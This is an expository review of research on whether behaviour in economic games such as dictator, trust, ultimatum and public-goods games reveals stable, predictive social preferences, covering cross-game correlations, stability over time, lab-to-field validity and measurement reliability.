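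Rostovtseva and colleagues studied 168 people and found that the two dimensions accounted for 25.2% and 15.4% of the variation, or 40.6% together. They used principal component analysis, so these percentages do refer to the total variation, and their sum is close to the 46% calculated above. They also caution that the second dimension changed considerably when they included ultimatum offers, which the earlier study had not collected. The choice of games therefore partly determines which traits a researcher finds.

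### A stricter test on individuals

Blanco and colleagues tested whether people's preference parameters were consistent across games, using 72 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London. Everyone played four games once each and took both roles in the ultimatum game and the sequential prisoner's dilemma, for six roles in all. Nobody learned what the others had done until the end, when a random draw decided which game they would be paid for. Eleven participants gave answers that did not yield a clear estimate of their preferences, so the main analysis covers 61.

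Blanco and colleagues estimated each participant's envy parameter from the lowest offer they would accept, and their guilt parameter from their choices between keeping £20 and an equal split. They used these parameters to predict the other four decisions. The table compares the predictions with what happened.

| Decision | Parameter value that should lead to it | People with that value | People who made the decision | Of those with that value | Of the rest |
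|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Guilt above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | Guilt below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | Envy below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | Guilt below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the public-goods game, the theory predicted about how many people would contribute nothing, but it did little better than chance at predicting which ones. Twenty people had guilt parameters so low that they should have contributed nothing, and 17 people did contribute nothing, but only seven people were in both groups. An overlap of five or six would be expected if the parameter were unrelated to contributions.

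Beliefs can explain some of the failures. Someone with a high guilt parameter may contribute nothing because she expects nothing from her partner, and the experiment did not record what people expected. But beliefs cannot explain why 13 people with low guilt parameters contributed, since the formula rules out contributions from them whatever they believed. The first-mover prediction also depends on beliefs, because the threshold of 0.52 assumes that people correctly anticipate how many second movers will reciprocate.

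The second move in the prisoner's dilemma tests the formula without any assumption about beliefs. Here the pattern was the reverse. Among people with low guilt parameters, 80% defected, compared with 54% of the others, so the parameter did help to distinguish individuals, although the difference was only borderline significant. But nearly twice as many people defected as the formula predicted. A formula can therefore help to rank individuals without accurately predicting how the group behaves, and vice versa.

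Blanco and colleagues also fitted one pair of parameters to everyone's choices at once. The best fit was an envy parameter of 0.91 and a guilt parameter of 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. These values describe a moderately inequality-averse person and fit the aggregate data well, but they don't describe many of the participants well. Envy and guilt were uncorrelated across individuals, and 23 of the 61 participants had more guilt than envy, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody's guilt exceeds their envy.

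The correlations between the six decisions in the same experiment are evidence of rank-order consistency. The second move is the choice a player makes after the first mover has cooperated.

| | Equal-split choices | Ultimatum offer | Public-goods contribution | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum acceptable offer | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Equal-split choices | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
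| Ultimatum offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Public-goods contribution | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| First move | | | | | 0.43 |

The minimum acceptable offer correlates with what the same person offers as proposer, but its average correlation with decisions in the other games is only 0.05. The remaining five decisions correlate with one another at 0.25 on average. Peysakhovich and colleagues found a similar but stronger pattern. Cooperating as second mover is the decision most closely connected to the rest.

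Some people were consistent across all four decisions. Nine participants offered an equal split, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their money to the public good. Eleven did none of these things. If the decisions had been unrelated, we would expect about eight such people instead of 20. But the formula doesn't explain this consistency well. For example, a person who readily cooperates as first mover should have a low envy parameter, but the nine cooperators did not. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the cooperators may be responding to a norm of cooperating and demanding the same from others.

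People's expectations of others may explain other correlations. People who cooperate as second movers are more likely to cooperate as first movers, although inequality aversion doesn't predict this and might even predict the opposite. People tend to expect others to behave as they do, so a participant who would reciprocate cooperation expects more reciprocation, which makes cooperating first look safer. The link between what people offer in the ultimatum game and the minimum they would accept could arise in the same way. Someone who would reject £6 may offer more than £6 for fear that the other player would also reject £6.

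Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula works for groups because it can stand in for several motives, and fails for individuals because a person with one of these motives strongly need not have the others. They also consider the economist Colin Camerer's suggestion that players take more care of another person when they are the last to affect that person's payoff. This could explain why the equal-split choices correlate with the second move in the prisoner's dilemma but not with ultimatum offers, which the responder can veto. It doesn't explain why the second move also correlates with public-goods contributions and ultimatum offers. On Blanco and colleagues' account, preferences estimated in one game should reliably predict behaviour only in games where the same motives dominate, and it is hard to know in advance which games those are.

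### How both findings can hold

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the small sample. With 61 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about one time in three. The correlation of 0.13 between equal-split choices and public-goods contributions, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.4. The experiment can rule out very strong consistency between these decisions, but it cannot show that there is none.

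The choice of games also matters. In all four cooperation decisions in the study by Peysakhovich and colleagues, people choose how much money to hand over, and the recipient cannot reject it. Blanco and colleagues deliberately chose games with different strategic structures. Other varied sets of games have also produced low correlations. Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) found an average of 0.22 across seven games. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied a panel designed to represent the Norwegian population and found correlations between 0.05 and 0.25 for decisions to give or cooperate. They also compared dictator giving with public-goods contributions in three other countries and found correlations of 0.31 in the United States, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. Nationality may not explain these differences, because the samples ranged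 from about 200 to 600 people and the Swedish and Austrian samples were students.

Researchers also disagree about how large a correlation must be to count as evidence of a trait. Haesevoets and colleagues regarded 0.22 as weak because its square is less than 5%. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) reply in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* that squaring the correlation is a mistake here. If a trait accounts for 22% of the variation in each of two games, and the remaining variation is unrelated between them, the games will correlate at 0.22. Knowing someone's score in one game would still remove less than 5% of the uncertainty about their score in the other. McAuliffe and colleagues are right about the existence of a trait, but the 5% is the relevant figure for someone who has run only one game and wants to predict another.

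The strongest challenge to Blanco and colleagues' negative result comes from *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (2019), in which Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues tried to measure preferences more cleanly. They asked a large and varied sample of Danes to choose repeatedly between 50 kroner for each player and an unequal division, which put the participant ahead of the other person in half of the choices and behind in the other half. One choice, for example, was whether to give up 20 kroner so that the other person got 25 more, even though the participant would end up behind. Participants had no opponent to fear or reward, so strategy and reciprocity could not influence the estimates as they can influence a minimum acceptable offer.

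Hedegaard and colleagues then predicted what each participant would do as a receiver in a trust game and as a contributor in a public-goods game. For the public-goods game they also asked participants what they expected others to contribute, which removes one of the gaps in the earlier experiment. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour, and the measured preferences predicted it better than any of 21 other variables, including measures of personality, attitudes and cognitive ability. This is good evidence of some parameter consistency. But the best of 22 predictors can still be inaccurate, so a person's actual contribution could be far from the predicted one.

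A standard dictator game did much worse. Giving in it did not correlate well with behaviour in either of the other games, even though researchers often use it to measure the same preferences. One reason may be that the game does not measure what a person would do when behind. In the Danish data, concern for others when ahead appears unrelated to concern for others when behind, so a game that measures only one cannot be used to infer the other.

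A useful profile may also not require a pair of exact numbers for each person's preferences. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, found that sorting people into three types substantially improved predictions of their behaviour in additional games. Estimating preferences separately for each person improved the predictions little or not at all beyond that. Individual estimates contain errors, and some of these average out when a type is based on many similar people. Reporting someone's guilt parameter as 0.38 may therefore be no more useful than describing them as moderately altruistic.

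Different methods produce different types. Hedegaard and colleagues classified about a third of the Danes as altruistic, 23% as inequality averse, 20% as selfish and 14% as mainly concerned with helping whoever has least. But the 2019 version of *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* reports that no purely selfish type emerged. The two studies sampled different populations and used different rules for deciding when a small concern for others counts as none. Labels such as "selfish" are therefore hard to compare between studies, even when both find that people's types help predict their behaviour.

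Beliefs about other people limit how consistently people behave across games, even among those with the same preferences. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* reports that such beliefs predicted how much people sent in the trust game and contributed to a public good, but not their behaviour in three other roles where the authors had not expected beliefs to matter. Most direct comparisons between these effects were not statistically significant, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it would help explain some of the low correlations. A generous person who expects others to return little may consistently follow the same preferences while giving a lot as a dictator and sending little as a truster.

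### A cooperative trait or a way of playing games

Even if the same people tend to give in different games, the correlations could reflect how they react to the unusual situation the games share rather than how cooperative they are in general. In each game, the money is a windfall, the partner is a stranger, nobody will find out who gave what, and an experimenter is collecting the results.

In the second experiment by Peysakhovich and colleagues, with 497 participants, people who cooperated more in the games were also more willing to help without pay when the experimenters asked. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that cooperation in the games also correlated with stated support for cooperative values, but not with people's reports of how often they had cooperated in the past.

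To separate the possible sources of the correlations, McAuliffe and colleagues divided each decision into a part common to all the games, a part specific to one game and a part due to noise. Estimating these parts requires measuring behaviour in each game several times, and Peysakhovich and colleagues had measured it only once. So McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people play six rounds each of the dictator game and both roles in the trust game. In most sessions, participants had a different partner in each round of a game. They also filled in questionnaires about altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and the researchers later asked the participants' friends and relatives to answer the same questions about them.

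A model with a separate factor for each of the three roles fitted the 18 decisions well, while a single-factor model fitted them badly. The three factors were strongly correlated. Corrected for noise, the correlations between roles ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. The average correlation between people's first decisions in each role was 0.37, close to the 0.41 found in the larger online experiment. These results are what we would expect if behaviour in each game partly reflects a common tendency and partly reflects something specific to that game.

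McAuliffe and colleagues defined the common tendency as whatever the other roles had in common with returning money in the trust game. They saw returning money as the most typical case of cooperation, since someone has taken a risk for you and created a gain that you can share. In the first session, this tendency correlated modestly with most of the questionnaire scores. But when 200 of the participants played again at least a week later, most of the correlations shrank.

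| Questionnaire score | Correlation with play in the first session | Correlation with play in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, own report | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, friends and relatives | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, own report | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, friends and relatives | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, own report | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, friends and relatives | 0.33 | 0.24 |

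In the first session, every correlation was statistically significant except the one with self-reported trustworthiness. In the second, only the correlation with trustworthiness as judged by friends and relatives was significant. The loss of participants partly explains this difference, and a change from 0.17 to 0.15 is very small. But the correlation with self-reported trust fell by more than chance would readily explain.

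McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that people became used to the laboratory. Cooperating usually benefits people in everyday life because others remember it, and they may bring the habit into an experiment where nobody can remember who cooperated. After one session, they have had time to notice that generosity brings no reward there. Average dictator gifts fell from 36% to 29% between the sessions, and average returns in the trust game fell from 42% to 36%. The amount that people sent in the trust game barely changed, and sending is the only one of the three decisions that can earn them money even in a one-shot game with a stranger.

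This explanation fits the pattern well, but the researchers had not set out to test it, and they present it as a hypothesis for future work. If it is correct, experience changes what a game measures. A first-time player's gift would reveal something about how they treat people in ordinary life, while an experienced player's gift would reveal more about how they behave when they know nobody is keeping track. Peysakhovich and colleagues recruited their online participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where many people have played such games before. The correlations between these participants' decisions could therefore be real but describe only how experienced players behave in anonymous games.

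The most recent evidence is more favourable to a general tendency. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, combined data from 22 studies and compared decisions in several games with questionnaires about helping, punishing and moral courage. Agreement was strongest for helping and weakest for punishing. This again suggests that helping and punishing need separate scores, and that punishment scores from games need more caution, because people who say they punish wrongdoers are not especially likely to do so in an experiment.

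### Stability over time

A disposition should also persist from one month to the next. In the study by McAuliffe and colleagues, people's scores in the same task correlated at between 0.60 and 0.71 across the two sessions. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, if Anna gave more than Ben in the first session, there was a roughly 70% to 75% chance that she also gave more in the second. People's ranking was fairly stable even though the average gift fell, which is possible because a correlation does not change if everybody gives £1 less.

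Peysakhovich and colleagues compared decisions that 345 people had made an average of 124 days apart and found a correlation of 0.36. Hedegaard and colleagues describe this as a comparison across five different games. If so, the 0.36 reflects a change of game as well as the passage of time. It is only a little below the 0.41 that the first experiment found between different games played on the same occasion, which suggests that the four-month gap made little difference.

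The Norwegian panel allows a similar comparison, because Reigstad and colleagues collected decisions in two waves about four months apart. In the first wave, dictator gifts and public-goods contributions correlated at 0.22. First-wave contributions correlated at 0.24 with gifts in a modified dictator game in the second wave, so time again did not seem to weaken the relation. But even gifts in the two dictator games correlated at only 0.25. The games differed in the sums involved and the amounts people could choose, and in the later version the least generous of three dictators could lose money as a punishment. These differences appear to have considerably changed how people ranked by generosity.

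Reigstad and colleagues nevertheless describe cooperative behaviour as highly stable, for two reasons. The first is that people's earlier behaviour predicted their later average. Norwegians who had given nothing in both games in the first wave cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second, compared with about 50% for those who had given something and about 60% for those who had given everything. In the American data, the rate for those who had given nothing was 21%. The differences between groups are substantial, but people at the extremes did not stay there.

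The other reason is an index of how similar a person's choices were in the two waves. It equals one minus the difference between the person's average cooperation in each wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who moved from 0.4 to 0.6 would score 0.8. Reigstad and colleagues count a score above 0.67 as high stability, and 70.8% of people in the two countries reached it.

Many people would score high on this index even if they had no stable tendencies. If people's averages were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and were unrelated across the two waves, about 55% of people would still score above 0.67. The figure would be higher if most people chose amounts near the middle, as many do in these games. The index therefore overstates stability, and the correlations are a better guide.

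Studies over longer intervals have had mixed results. The preferences Hedegaard and colleagues measured predicted behaviour even though some of the experiments were more than a year apart. Reigstad and colleagues review earlier work in which public-goods contributions were stable over long periods in rural Vietnam, but people's choices in games in Paraguay were much less stable than their survey answers. The games themselves may therefore cause some of the instability, because mood, attention or a misreading of the instructions can easily affect a single choice about a small sum.

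Twin studies suggest that genes contribute to some of these differences. In *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, Cesarini and colleagues (2008) attributed between 10% and 20% of the variation in sending and returning money to genetic differences. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, Wallace and colleagues (2007) attributed more than 40% of the variation in rejections to genetic differences. Each estimate concerns a single game, so neither shows whether the same genetic differences affect cooperation in general.

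## Whether games predict how people behave outside the laboratory

Someone who gives generously in every game may still walk past a charity collector, so calling that person generous requires evidence that game scores predict what people do when nobody seems to be running an experiment. Researchers have tested this by observing the same people in games and in ordinary situations. Behaviour in the two is weakly related on average, though the relation can be strong when the game closely resembles the ordinary situation.

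### Why games might not generalise

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, assume that people trade money off against the moral cost of an action. They write the value of an action as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v),

where a is the action, v the amount at stake, n the strength of the social norm against the action and s how closely other people are watching. W is the effect on the person's wealth, and M is the moral cost or benefit. A selfish choice has a higher moral cost if it does more harm, breaks a stronger norm or has more witnesses.

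Suppose keeping all £10 would make a dictator feel as bad as losing £6 if an experimenter were watching, but only as bad as losing £2 if nobody would ever know. Suppose also that giving half, which costs her £5, would remove the bad feeling. She then gives half under observation and nothing in private, although her preferences are the same. Participants know that an experimenter is recording their choices, so Levitt and List expect games to exaggerate generosity compared with settings where there is less scrutiny. People also watch each other in everyday life, and Levitt and List use the same model to explain why travellers tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and why they probably tip more in front of business clients.

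Levitt and List generally expect money to matter more, relative to fairness, as the sums grow. Keeping all of £10,000 would feel worse than keeping all of a small sum, but giving half away would cost the dictator £5,000. Levitt and List add that people who volunteer for experiments may differ from people who don't, and that abstract games leave out much of the context that affects decisions. Games also restrict what players can do. In List's dictator games, many players stopped giving once they could take money as well, and participants in games usually can't ask a friend for advice.

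Most of these arguments concern average generosity, which can change without affecting how people rank. But if Anna gives more than Ben only because the experimenter is watching, while Ben gives because he cares about the recipient, their order could reverse outside the laboratory. Levitt and List's model allows for this, since the moral cost of an action can vary from person to person.

Falk and Heckman replied in *Lab experiments are a major source of knowledge in the social sciences* (2009) that laboratory experiments are well suited to investigating most of these problems. An experimenter can vary the stakes, the scrutiny or the kind of participant and see what changes. Colin Camerer, replying in *The promise and success of lab-field generalizability in experimental economics* (2011), took a more favourable view of the existing evidence. He also claimed, in a passage that Galizzi and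 Navarro-Martinez quote, that most experimental economists agree that "realism, generalizability, or external validity are not especially important".

That position is reasonable when an experiment tests a general theory, and Levitt and List themselves accept this exception. If a theory implies that everyone will contribute nothing to a public good, a laboratory game can refute it even if the game resembles nothing outside the laboratory. But the argument doesn't help someone who wants to profile a player. More laboratory experiments can't show whether games predict behaviour outside unless somebody also observes the same people there.

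### Seven games and a request for help

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez made the most systematic comparison of this kind at the London School of Economics, with 363 people who were mostly current or former students. Participants came to three sessions in one week. In the first, they rated how often they had done each of 20 kind things, such as giving money to a charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven one-shot games: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public-goods game. The extra dictator, ultimatum and trust games ensured that everyone acted as a dictator and responded to the same ultimatum offer and the same trust-game transfer.

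The researchers were interested in what happened after the third session, which was an unrelated task about consumer products. They paid each participant £30 in a fixed mix of notes and coins and let people leave about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant approached each person with one of five requests.

| Request | People with usable data | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
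| Help to carry two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a charity for children in developing countries | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's own research | 48 | 50% |

Participants behaved fairly consistently across the games, with several correlations between their decisions above 0.4. But those decisions barely predicted who would help. The 2015 version of the paper compares eight game decisions with the five requests and with a combined measure of the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that one of 40 correlations was significant in the published version, and none was after correcting for the number of tests.

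The games were slightly better at predicting what people said they had done in the past. People who gave more in the dictator game, returned more of a £5 transfer in the trust game or contributed more in the public goods game also tended to report more kind acts, but none of these correlations was above 0.2.

The experiment was better at ruling out strong relations than weak ones. Each participant faced only one request, so a typical correlation was based on about 50 people, or about 25 if only half of the participants had made the game decision. A sample of 50 would detect a true correlation of 0.14 only about one time in six. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left little variation to predict. The combined measure of donations is more informative because it covers 180 people, enough to almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.3 with a decision that everyone made, such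 as the dictator gift.

The ultimatum game was also a poor measure. Every participant responded to an offer of £5 out of £10, and roughly one in seven rejected it. Neither a selfish nor an inequality-averse person has a reason to reject an even split, so most of these rejections probably came from confusion or carelessness.

For the published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that its average correlation between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.14, if Anna gave more than Ben in a game, there is about a 54% chance that she would also be more generous than him outside the laboratory. These figures may be too high, because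 studies that find a correlation are easier to publish than studies that don't.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can dismiss a failed prediction by saying that the game was never about the behaviour in question, and can justify a successful one with an analogy they think of afterwards. A defender of the games could say, for example, that nobody should expect a trust game to predict gifts to charity. To find out what economists expect in advance, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading journals, 34 of which linked a game to a setting outside the laboratory. Charity came up in 28% of the dictator-game papers and 22% of the public-goods papers, but in none of the few papers on trust or ultimatum games.

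Many of the 40 correlations in the LSE experiment therefore paired a game with a behaviour that few economists would expect it to predict. This makes the low success rate less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the dictator game also failed to predict donations.

### Games built to match a situation

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a dictator game would predict donations better if it resembled them more closely. They recruited 440 people from their university's participant pool, and most of them first played one or two versions of a dictator game with about €5. A few days later, participants came back for an unrelated task, received €15 in notes and small change, and walked out through a square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they followed its links.

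| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant receives the gift | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives the gift | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives the gift, and dictators have earned their money | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| As above, but a collector with a bucket asks for the gift in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

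Most of the improvement came when dictators had to earn their money by typing sequences of letters and numbers. Before that change, people who would later give nothing in the square gave the charity an average of €1.96 out of €5 in the laboratory. They were apparently generous with money they hadn't earned, as Levitt and List's critique implies. The personal request in the last version added little, and the difference between 0.58 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

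A correlation of 0.65 is about as high as those McAuliffe and colleagues found when people repeated the same game a week or more later. It is less surprising given how closely the last version resembled the request in the square, since in both a woman with a bucket asked for a donation to a well-known charity. Some participants may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it. People who had not played the game gave similar amounts in the square, so playing it didn't noticeably change the average donation, but individuals could still have repeated their earlier choices. Donations in the last version were unrelated to interest in volunteering.

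Evidence from people's livelihoods is harder to dismiss as artificial. In *Conditional cooperation and costly monitoring explain success in forest commons management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld used a public-goods game to measure conditional cooperation among members of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because these members put more effort into monitoring how others used the forest.

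The game poses much the same problem as the forest, where each member gains by taking more wood but everyone gains if all hold back. But the main comparison is between groups, so it is weaker evidence about whether one villager's score predicts that villager's behaviour. Being in a well-run group may also make people more cooperative in the game, because they have good reason to expect cooperation and to match it.

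Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count this study among seven earlier ones that found a relation between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory. Five others found no relation, and fourteen had mixed results. Voors and colleagues, for example, concluded in 2012 that play in laboratory experiments does not predict behaviour in natural settings.

### One act or many

A correlation may also be weak because a single act is weak evidence about a person. Someone may refuse to carry boxes because she is late or has a bad back, and a generous person may decline to donate because he gave to the same charity the day before. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiment, donations in the square correlated with interest in volunteering at only 0.02 among 366 people. A game that measured only what these two acts had in common could hardly be expected to predict both well.

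Suppose a general trait of helpfulness affects both acts equally and nothing else connects them. The correlation between the acts is then the square of each act's correlation with the trait. If the acts correlate at the estimated 0.02, even a perfect measure of helpfulness would correlate with each act at only √0.02, or about 0.14. If researchers could average 50 such acts for each person, the effects of particular circumstances would largely cancel out, and the same measure would correlate with the average at about 0.71. These figures are only illustrative because the estimate of 0.02 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and if the true correlation is zero, the two acts share no trait for a game to measure.

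Wang and Navarro-Martinez examined the benefit of averaging in a second paper, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023). Participants recorded their kind acts every day for two weeks and played three games on seven occasions. The games again correlated weakly with single acts, but they predicted kind acts much better when the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of play. However, participants reported their own acts, so a wish to appear kind might have affected both the diaries and the games.

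These results suggest that averaging people's choices over repeated plays of an abstract game may help to identify those who are more helpful than others over many occasions. Observing someone in a very similar situation seems a better way to predict whether they will give money to a collector on a particular afternoon. Wang and Navarro-Martinez draw much the same distinction and still see a use for abstract games in measuring general tendencies.

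Personality questionnaires did no better than abstract games at predicting single acts. Participants in the first study also answered questions about empathy and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. The correlations of these scores with donations and with interest in volunteering were all between −0.15 and 0.15. Those for the standard dictator game were similar, at 0.21 for donations and 0.16 for interest in volunteering.

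### Traits need an occasion

Questionnaires can still help identify what a game measures. If dictator giving expresses a general trait, people who describe themselves as having that trait should give more. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 3,523 results from 770 studies relating 51 traits to behaviour in six types of game. The average correlations between a trait and generous or cooperative play ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

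Even the highest of these correlations, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people play. Noise in the games isn't the main reason. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 between repeated measurements of behaviour in the same game. With a reliability of 0.70, removing all the noise from a game would raise a correlation of 0.26 only to about 0.31.

They offer another reason to expect low averages: a trait affects behaviour only when the situation gives people a chance to express it, which psychologists call an affordance. Forgiveness, for example, can't affect what someone does until somebody has wronged them. Averaging over games where a trait is relevant and games where it isn't will therefore make its influence look weaker than it is in the relevant ones.

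Thielmann and colleagues identify four main affordances. A player may be able to exploit someone, as in the dictator game. A player may be able to repay kind or unkind treatment, as a trust-game receiver or an ultimatum responder can. The outcome may depend on what another person does, which a trust-game sender cannot know in advance. Or gains now may conflict with gains later, as when villagers who take too many fish this year leave fewer for the next. Most traits that predicted behaviour were plausibly connected to at least one affordance, most often the opportunity to exploit.

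The HEXACO model of personality, which describes people by six broad traits, provides a useful test because it splits cooperativeness into two of them. Honesty-humility includes treating people fairly even when one could exploit them. Agreeableness here means being patient and forgiving with people who have behaved badly. In the dictator game, the partner is powerless and has done nothing wrong, so honesty-humility should affect how much the dictator gives and agreeableness should not. In the ultimatum game, a responder who receives a low offer has something to forgive, so agreeableness should make acceptance more likely. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) cites earlier studies that found both patterns.

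Their own experiments, with 560 participants, compared dictator games with "generosity games", in which a player's own payment is fixed and the player decides only how much the partner receives, so the player cannot profit at the partner's expense. Honesty-humility predicted how much people gave in the dictator games but not in the generosity games. People prone to irritability and anger gave less in the generosity games but not in the dictator games.

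Zhao and colleagues also divided Big Five agreeableness into compassion (concern for others) and politeness (which includes respecting others and following social norms). Politeness predicted generosity across all the games and compassion did not, although they had expected compassion to matter more when generosity was free. Some of what looks like altruism in these games may therefore be good manners, which would fit List's suggestion that dictators follow a norm.

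Affordances could become another way to explain any result after the fact. Thielmann and colleagues limit this risk by deriving their predictions from the games' rules and the traits' definitions. For several traits, the correlations within the games followed the predicted pattern.

The same reasoning applies to the requests at LSE. Carrying boxes gives nobody a chance to punish unfairness, so ultimatum rejections shouldn't predict who helps. Lending a phone to a stranger involves trust, because the stranger could run off with it, so people who send more in the trust game should be more willing to lend. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found no significant relation between the two, but only about half of the 44 people who faced that request had been senders, which is far too few to test the prediction.

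## How many games and repetitions a profile needs

If scores in two games correlate at 0.4, a player's score in one accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other, because 0.4 squared is 0.16. At that correlation, using dictator gifts to predict public-goods contributions typically gives errors only about 8% smaller than predicting the average contribution for everybody. A battery of several games predicts better, and a simple formula gives the size of the improvement.

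### Adding games

Suppose *k* games all correlate with one another at *r*, and a researcher puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. The reliability of the average is

*k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. It works because what the games have in common adds up across the battery, while the peculiarities of each game partly cancel out. In the study by Peysakhovich and colleagues, the average correlation between the four cooperation decisions was 0.407. If each score has a variance of 1, the sum of the four has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.407 = 8.88. The common part contributes 16 × 0.407 = 6.51 of this, or 73%.

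The table also applies the formula to the lower average of 0.22 that Haesevoets and colleagues found across seven games.

| Number of games | Reliability if games correlate at 0.407 | Reliability if games correlate at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

A reliability of 0.73 means the average of these four games should correlate at 0.73 with the average of four other games of the same kind. That is respectable for a personality test. The meta-analysis *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* reports average stability coefficients of 0.69 to 0.76 for Big Five questionnaires. The comparison is loose because those coefficients come from giving the same questionnaire twice, while the 0.73 comes from different games played on one occasion.

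Even a reliable average is a limited guide to any single game. With correlations of 0.407 between games, the average of four games accounts for about 30% of the variation in a fifth, and the average of eight for about 34% of the variation in a ninth. Adding more games can't raise this figure above 41%, because the rest of the variation is specific to the new game or random. A long battery can therefore show which of two players is more cooperative overall but still poorly predict what either will do in a new game.

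### Epstein's averages and Mischel's doubts

Personality psychologists argued for decades about what such averages mean. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) looks back on the dispute that followed his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Researchers had assumed that a more conscientious person would behave more conscientiously than others in almost any situation, but they kept finding low correlations between behaviour in different situations. In one early study, Theodore Newcomb recorded how extraverted 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations, such as how much they talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

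Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 by arguing for averaging behaviour over many occasions, an approach Wang and Navarro-Martinez later tested on daily kind acts. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that departures from a person's usual behaviour then tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging could have changed Newcomb's result. If behaviour correlates at 0.14 between any two of 21 situations, its average over all 21 has a reliability of 0.77. The same data can support both the claim that behaviour varies greatly between situations and the claim that some boys were reliably more extraverted than others.

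Mischel accepts that averages reveal stable overall differences between people, but he objects that averaging treats all the variation between situations as noise, when some of it is characteristic of the person. He gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards people who have power over him, and the other does the opposite. If both patterns persist, the two people differ in a way that their averages don't show.

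Mischel and his colleagues looked for such patterns among college students and, later, among children at another summer camp. In both groups, people's rank on a trait changed from one type of situation to another. The students also behaved consistently over time within each type of situation. Much of the variation was still random, as Mischel acknowledges, so a researcher has to observe each type of situation more than once to tell a pattern from chance.

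The same can happen with games. Suppose one model consistently gives generously as a dictator and returns little in the trust game, while another consistently does the reverse. Epstein's method correctly describes them as equally generous overall, but Mischel's would be more useful for choosing between them for a job that involves repaying favours.

### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

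Noise in two scores makes the correlation between them lower than the correlation between the underlying tendencies. If the errors in the two scores are independent, dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities removes the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Suppose dictator gifts and public-goods contributions correlate at 0.30, and each has a reliability of 0.60. Correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. McAuliffe and colleagues made a similar correction by fitting a factor model to people's repeated decisions.

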